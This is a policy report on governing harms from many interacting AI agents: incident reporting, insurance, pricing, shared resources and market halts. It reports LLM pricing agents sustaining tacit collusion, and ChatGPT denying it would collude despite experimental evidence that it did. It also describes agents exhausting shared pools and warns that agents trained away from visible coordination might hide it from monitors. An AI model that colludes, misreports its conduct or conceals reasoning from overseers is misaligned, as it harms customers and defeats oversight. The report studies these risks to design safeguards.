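The PM&C review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that agents cause. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but the review itself created no new duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Ministers plan to make reporting compulsory and create a regulator (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator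 after OpenAI breach*, 2026). The plan also includes "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting, and liability and redress, among ten gaps in AI regulation.

Penalties that punish disclosure more than silence can discourage companies from reporting incidents. A law could reduce the fine for a company that reports quickly and increase it for one that conceals an incident. It should require the company to notify the affected organization as well as the regulator, since only that organization can fix the vulnerability in its own system.

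### Insurance and dispute procedures

Insurance helps when the party at fault can't pay. If the bankrupt vendor had liability cover, the technician might still collect the missing $20,000. Insurers can also require logs, tests and spending limits before they sell a policy. But a firm's existing cover may not include its agents. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A firm can also lose its cover if it notifies the insurer late, which is another reason to report an incident quickly.

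Insurance doesn't remove the need to establish what caused a failure. If the supplier's and carrier's insurers blame each other's clients, the manufacturer may wait longer for compensation than if no insurers were involved. A first-party policy, which pays the manufacturer for its own losses from delay, avoids this wait and leaves the manufacturer's insurer to pursue whoever was responsible.

A lawsuit makes little sense for a $1,500 claim. A marketplace's dispute process or an arbiter could decide the claim from the signed logs in a few days, for a fixed fee. The decision would bind only parties that agreed to the procedure, so the carrier would have to agree to it too, and the injured technician could still go to court.

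The firms can also agree in advance on what happens when an entry is missing. A sensible rule would let an agent change a booking only on a signed request, and make its principal bear the cost if the agent can't produce one. The arbiter then wouldn't have to find out why the truck came on July 2. The carrier changed the date and has no signed request, so it would pay the $1,500.

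## Governing effects that no single organization can see or stop

Some harm comes from what many agents do together, even when every agent follows its instructions and every firm keeps its contracts. Prices settle above the competitive level, a shared service runs out of capacity, or a market swings sharply because many agents reacted alike. Each firm's own logs may look normal. An arbiter can settle the claim over the late valves because somebody's agent changed a booking, but these harms can't be traced to a single event like that.

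### How prices can rise without an agreement

Suppose four suppliers sell similar valves, and each has an agent that resets its price every morning. The agents see each other's prices but exchange no messages. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) calculated the profits in a simulated market like this one, where each unit costs 1.00 to make. The competitive price is 1.33, at which no firm could earn more that day by changing its own price. One company that owned all four firms would charge 2.05.

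| Prices | Profit of one firm | Profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All four charge 1.33 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| All four charge 2.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The firm cuts to 1.50 and its rivals stay at 2.05 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

Undercutting earns the firm an extra 0.14 on the first day. If its rivals then go back to the competitive price for good, it earns 0.12 less than before on every later day, and by the third day it has lost more than it gained. More generally, let δ be the value of a dollar of tomorrow's profit today. Keeping the high price pays if

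0.20 / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.34 + 0.08δ / (1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54. A firm that changes its prices daily cares about tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so its δ is close to 1.

The agents only need to learn that rivals match price cuts and often follow increases; they don't have to solve this equation. Economists call the result tacit collusion, and customers such as the manufacturer pay higher prices because of it. Reid and colleagues point out that the collusion usually benefits the firms whose agents do it, so those firms have little reason to look for it.

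### Evidence from petrol stations and experiments

The best evidence from a real market predates today's agents and comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in their pricing. Stations without local competitors did not increase their margins. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. Reid and colleagues put the increase at roughly 36%, while a 2020 working paper by Assad estimated 28% for pairs of stations. If the software had merely forecast demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation.

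Language-model agents can end up setting high prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation, and the agents did not know that their competitor was a program. Prices still ended above the competitive level. They were highest when the instructions repeated the emphasis on profit, and lower when they mentioned that a cheaper product usually sells more. Later runs with GPT-5.2 also produced high prices.

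Some agents had written in their plans that they should avoid a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a warning about price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than in the original run.

Real competitors may use different models. Lee compared small models from four companies in four-seller markets and measured how much of a monopoly's extra profit they captured. Groups of Claude agents captured 79%, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Of the mixed markets, only those with one agent of each model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

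In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest price, while Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more. So a regulator that punished only the firm that raised the price first would miss the firms that gained most.

Other differences between sellers do weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that ran an open DeepSeek model.

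| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both concerned with long-run profit | 22% |
| One concerned with long-run profit, one with immediate profit | 10% |
| One with less access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One with a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. In Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues' *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), agents that chose a new price every round after reading the full history, including rivals' prices, kept prices high. Agents that received only a summary and revised their pricing every 25 rounds moved toward the competitive level when they faced each other. An auditor who checks only an agent's instructions and model could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

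### What simulations can show about real markets

The experiments show that language-model agents can keep prices high without an agreement, but not how often they do so in practice. The simulated firms sell one product each, new competitors never enter, and no manager overrules the agent. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many complexities of real markets. According to Keppo and colleagues, firms have only recently begun to use such agents for pricing, so there is no large-scale public data yet. The results also depend heavily on the model and the number of sellers, so 22% is not a reliable forecast for valves.

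Petrol is also unusually well suited to tacit collusion, because stations sell nearly the same product and post their prices on large signs. The valve suppliers in this report's example quote privately. A supplier that undercuts its rivals may win the order before they find out, and they can't punish a price cut they don't see. The risk of collusion would be higher on a marketplace that publishes every quote.

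The manufacturer can make undercutting more attractive by replacing 12 monthly orders with one yearly contract. A supplier that offers a lower price then gains a year of sales before its rivals can respond. Asking the suppliers' agents whether they collude would be useless. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in their experiment.

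### Overusing a shared resource

Suppose the supplier runs a service that tells customers' agents which valves are in stock. It can answer 10,000 queries a day and has 50 customers, so an equal share is 200 queries each. But fresher information leads to better orders, so every agent checks once a minute, and together they use up the day's capacity in three hours and 20 minutes. If one agent instead spreads its 200 queries over the day, the service lasts only about four minutes longer, and that agent then loses access along with everyone else.

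Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint doesn't solve this problem, because a firm that holds its agent back leaves more for others. Agents may not consider the shared limit unless someone tells them about it.

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests this behaviour with simulated fisheries, pastures and polluted rivers. In a recent version described in *Theory of Scene* (2026), a pool starts with 100 units, and in each of up to 12 rounds, all agents take what they want at the same time. Whatever remains doubles, up to a maximum of 100. The pool collapses if it falls below 5.

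Five agents share a pool of 100 units, and whatever they leave each round doubles before the next. If each takes 10, they leave 50, which grows back to 100, so they can repeat this every round and collect 600 units over 12 rounds. If each takes 11, the pool shrinks to 90, then 70, then 30, and the agents empty it in the fourth round after collecting only 195. Even if only one takes 11 and the other four take 10, the pool is empty in the sixth round.

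*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small share of the models in the original study kept the resource going, mostly because the others failed to reason about long-term consequences. Better models may not solve the problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and in which capable models failed even when they had nothing to lose by coordinating.

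Letting agents make their own rules may not be enough either. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could write rules as short programs, vote on them and penalize large catches. In the hardest version, the fishery could not support all five. The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted them down. This is an extreme test, since few real services require anyone to leave for the others to survive, but it suggests that the firms, not their agents, should approve the limits.

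These games show what agents tend to do without enforced limits, so they provide little evidence about the stock service once the supplier's software blocks the 201st query.

### Many agents reacting alike

Suppose 200 manufacturers each order 400 valves a month, or 80,000 in total, and the industry can make 100,000. A news report predicts a shortage. Every purchasing agent sensibly places next month's order early, so this month's orders reach 160,000 and the shortage becomes real. As delivery times get longer, the agents take this as confirmation and order even further ahead. Some months later the warehouses are full and orders collapse, even though no agent exceeded its spending limit for any order.

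Human buyers also hoard, but agents can do it within minutes, and they may respond more uniformly if many run the same model and read the same news. Reid and colleagues describe a similar cycle in insurance. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and many customers' agents switch to it. The insurer raises its price in response to the demand, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest company, which then raises its price too.

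The standard example is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when trading algorithms contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices that temporarily erased about $1 trillion. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva use the crash to warn about interacting AI agents. But the trading algorithms were not language models, and neither the essay nor Reid and colleagues report a comparable event caused by language-model agents, so the evidence for this risk is weaker than the evidence on pricing.

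### Quotas and prices

The supplier can limit each customer to 200 stock queries a day. It should count queries by company, not by agent. Or it could charge one cent per query. An agent that checks every minute would then cost its company $14.40 a day, and most companies would probably tell their agents to check less often. A customer with an urgent order could still pay for more queries, but wealthy customers could also crowd out others. A free allowance of 200 queries, with a charge for each query beyond that, would combine the advantages of both.

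This is the easiest remedy to apply because the supplier owns the service and already knows who uses it. If nobody owns the resource, as with water in a river, a government or an association of users has to set the limit and get reliable data on how much each firm takes.

### Delays

Reid and colleagues suggest requiring a delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. If orders for valves took effect after a day, suppliers could announce spare capacity and buyers could cancel orders they no longer needed. A platform could impose the delay on its members with little data beyond the time of each order, but imposing it on a whole market would require a law.

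Rules about timing can backfire, though. German petrol stations used to change their prices up to 22 times a day on average, according to the Bundesregierung. Since April 1, 2026, stations may raise prices only at noon but can cut them at any time. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* that margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant change for diesel.

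They had pointed out that more predictable prices could make tacit coordination easier. Stations may also hesitate to cut a price if they can't raise it again until noon. But the rule took effect everywhere at once, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected stations for comparison, and they studied only the two weeks before and the two weeks after the change, during an energy crisis. The effect also seemed to fade over time. The result doesn't prove that delays always raise prices, but it is a good reason to test a delay in one part of a market first.

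The rule did help drivers somewhat, since prices are now reliably lowest in the late morning, but anyone who can't wait until then may pay much more. The average gap between a day's highest and lowest price reached a record 14.6 cents a litre for one common type of petrol, according to dpa's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules*.

### Automatic halts

A halt stops activity when it becomes abnormal, giving people time to find out why. During the flash crash, a five-second pause in one important futures market came just before prices began to recover. For agents, Reid and colleagues recommend slowing activity before stopping it. A valve marketplace might limit each firm to one order an hour when total orders double, and pause all new orders when they triple. It would need data on the volume of orders and cancellations across all firms, but not on who placed them or at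 what price.

Agents could learn to exploit a known threshold. China introduced automatic halts for its stock market in January 2016 and dropped them within a week, because investors seemed to rush to sell before the next halt. Reid and colleagues would therefore keep thresholds secret. But if thresholds are secret, firms can't plan for a halt or tell whether the operator applied it fairly, so an independent auditor should know the thresholds and check how the operator uses them.

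A halt on one platform may just send agents to another. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought operators together to arrange halts across platforms. It is also unclear whether an operator that stopped trading would be legally protected from claims by firms that lost sales.

### Monitoring across participants

If four suppliers raise their prices on the same day, they may be colluding, or steel may have become more expensive. A monitor can't tell which from one supplier's records. It needs prices and volumes from all four, and ideally their costs.

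Collecting this information also creates a risk. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices were much closer to the competitive level when one seller had less access to its rival's past prices. A database that every supplier can read could therefore help cause the problem it was meant to detect. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, also concerned competitors sharing information. Suppliers should send their data to a monitor that doesn't pass it on.

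Germany requires petrol stations to report price changes almost immediately and publishes all the prices, which makes enforcement easier. dpa's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026) reports that a consumer service used the official data to find that 2,995 of 15,240 stations had broken the noon rule, even though they could be fined up to €100,000, according to trans.info. But the stations can use the same data to watch each other. Austria, which has a similar rule, publishes only the prices of the cheaper half of stations, so a station has to keep its price low to be listed.

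Reid and colleagues also suggest monitoring agents' written reasoning for signs of coordination. Firms shouldn't train agents to avoid such signs, because the agents might learn to coordinate in ways that are harder to detect.

| Remedy | Who could impose it | Data that rivals would have to share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota or price | The resource's owner, or a government if it has none | Each firm's use, which the owner may already know | Firms can use false identities |
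| Delay | A platform for its members, or a law for a whole market | The time of each order | Holds up urgent orders and may make prices too predictable |
| Automatic halt | A platform, or several platforms under an agreement or law | Total orders and cancellations | Agents can move elsewhere or rush to act first |
| Monitoring | A platform or competition authority | Prices, volumes and preferably costs, in confidence | Leaks and false alarms |

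### Ostrom's conditions for shared resources

People have managed shared resources successfully for centuries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, and found that users often sustained them without selling them to one owner or handing control to the state. *Governing the Commons* (1990) identifies eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to meet. For the stock service, these conditions might look like this.

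| Condition | Application to the stock service |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only registered companies can use it |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Quotas rise when the supplier adds capacity |
| Users take part in making rules | Customers can vote to change the quotas |
| Monitoring | Customers can check how much each company uses |
| Graduated sanctions | A first violation brings a warning, later ones a slower connection and then suspension |
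| Cheap ways to resolve disputes | An arbiter decides within a day |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organize | A competition authority confirms that the quotas are not an illegal cartel |
| Several levels for larger systems | Each supplier sets quotas within rules for the whole industry |

The people who shared resources in Ostrom's studies often knew each other, expected to depend on the resource for years, and could see who was taking too much. By contrast, a firm's agents can exhaust a service in hours, and an anonymous firm can return under another name. Meeting Ostrom's conditions on boundaries and monitoring therefore requires verified identities.

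The conditions also apply differently to pricing. Organizing helps fishers protect a fishery by restraining each other, but it also helps suppliers restrain each other's price cuts, which harms their customers. Someone other than the sellers should therefore make the rules on prices.

Ostrom's work also helped popularize polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities govern parts of one domain. For the valves, suppliers could set quotas, marketplaces could halt orders and competition authorities could investigate prices. Different authorities can try different rules, and one authority's mistake doesn't affect the whole domain. However, problems that cross their boundaries may be nobody's responsibility, as with halts across platforms.

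### Who could set common rules

| Body | What it can do well | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Observe all its members, change rules quickly and suspend agents | It has no power elsewhere and may profit from high prices or heavy use |
| Industry consortium | Combine technical knowledge from many companies | Membership is voluntary, and rivals may write rules that suit themselves |
| Technical standards body | Define common identities, logs and halt messages | It usually can't make anyone use them |
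| National regulator | Demand data, impose fines and protect confidential information | Its powers largely end at the border, and it may act slowly |
| International body | Coordinate rules and tests between countries | It usually depends on national governments for enforcement |

These bodies could divide the work of running a halt across platforms, which none of them could do alone. A standards body would define the halt message, regulators would decide who may send it and who is protected from lawsuits, and platforms would carry out the halt. If the platforms operated in several countries, the regulators would also need to recognize each other's halts.

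International bodies may be most useful for testing. Boulanin and colleagues argue that competing AI companies should test their agents together in secure, neutral environments. In 2025, no framework required or enabled the companies to do this. The essay proposes that the International Telecommunication Union, the international network of AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, coordinate the work.

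### Current standards and laws

The Agentic AI Foundation has made the most progress on connecting agents. It oversees MCP, A2A and AGENTS.md, a format for files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Xiong and colleagues see its main value as a neutral place to manage new versions, changes and tests of whether products follow the protocols. They also warn that access to a tool is easier to standardize than trust in it. The protocols let agents exchange work, but they don't set quotas across firms, detect collusion or pause a market.

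The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, is working on Web Bot Auth, a way for automated visitors to sign their requests to websites. These signatures could help the supplier count queries by company.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

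Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organizations to limit risks before deployment, keep humans accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. Most of its advice concerns an organization's own agents, not the combined effects of many organizations' agents.

Some binding laws cover parts of the problem. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their uses and adds duties for makers of general-purpose models, but it has no specific rules for markets in which agents interact. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 325 has restricted pricing algorithms that several firms use and that draw on competitors' data. The California law applies when the algorithm is part of an illegal agreement or when someone coerces a firm into adopting the recommended price. It probably wouldn't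 cover four suppliers with separate agents that only watch each other's prices.

EU financial rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and exchanges to be able to halt trading. A marketplace for valves has no equivalent duty.

### Is existing law enough?

Many of the necessary powers already exist. Companies can't escape competition law by blaming software. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Suppliers can write quotas into contracts, and injured people can use liability and product safety law. Some authorities can act when nobody has broken the law. Since 2023, Germany's competition authority has been able to order remedies after a sector inquiry if it finds a serious and lasting disruption of competition.

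New rules could also do harm. The noon rule may have raised the margins it was meant to limit, and rules based on simulations of small models could soon be outdated.

But existing law has gaps in cases where no one makes a mistake. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes, and agents that independently learn not to undercut each other haven't made one. Contract law doesn't help a manufacturer that accepted the price. Liability law requires a defendant, and none of the 200 firms that ordered valves early did anything wrong. Lawsuits are also too slow to stop a rush of orders that lasts 20 minutes.

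This reply is strongest on monitoring and halts, because nobody can observe several platforms or stop them together without the power to do so. It is weaker on banning tacit collusion. A human shop owner may legally decide not to undercut a competitor's price, and a law that prohibited agents from doing the same would have to define what price they should have charged.

Competition authorities could start by requiring firms in markets with few sellers and public prices to provide confidential data. The data should include prices, when each firm began using an agent, what information the agent receives and how often it changes prices. If margins rise only where every seller uses an agent, as they did at German petrol stations, that evidence will support new pricing rules much more strongly than any simulation can.
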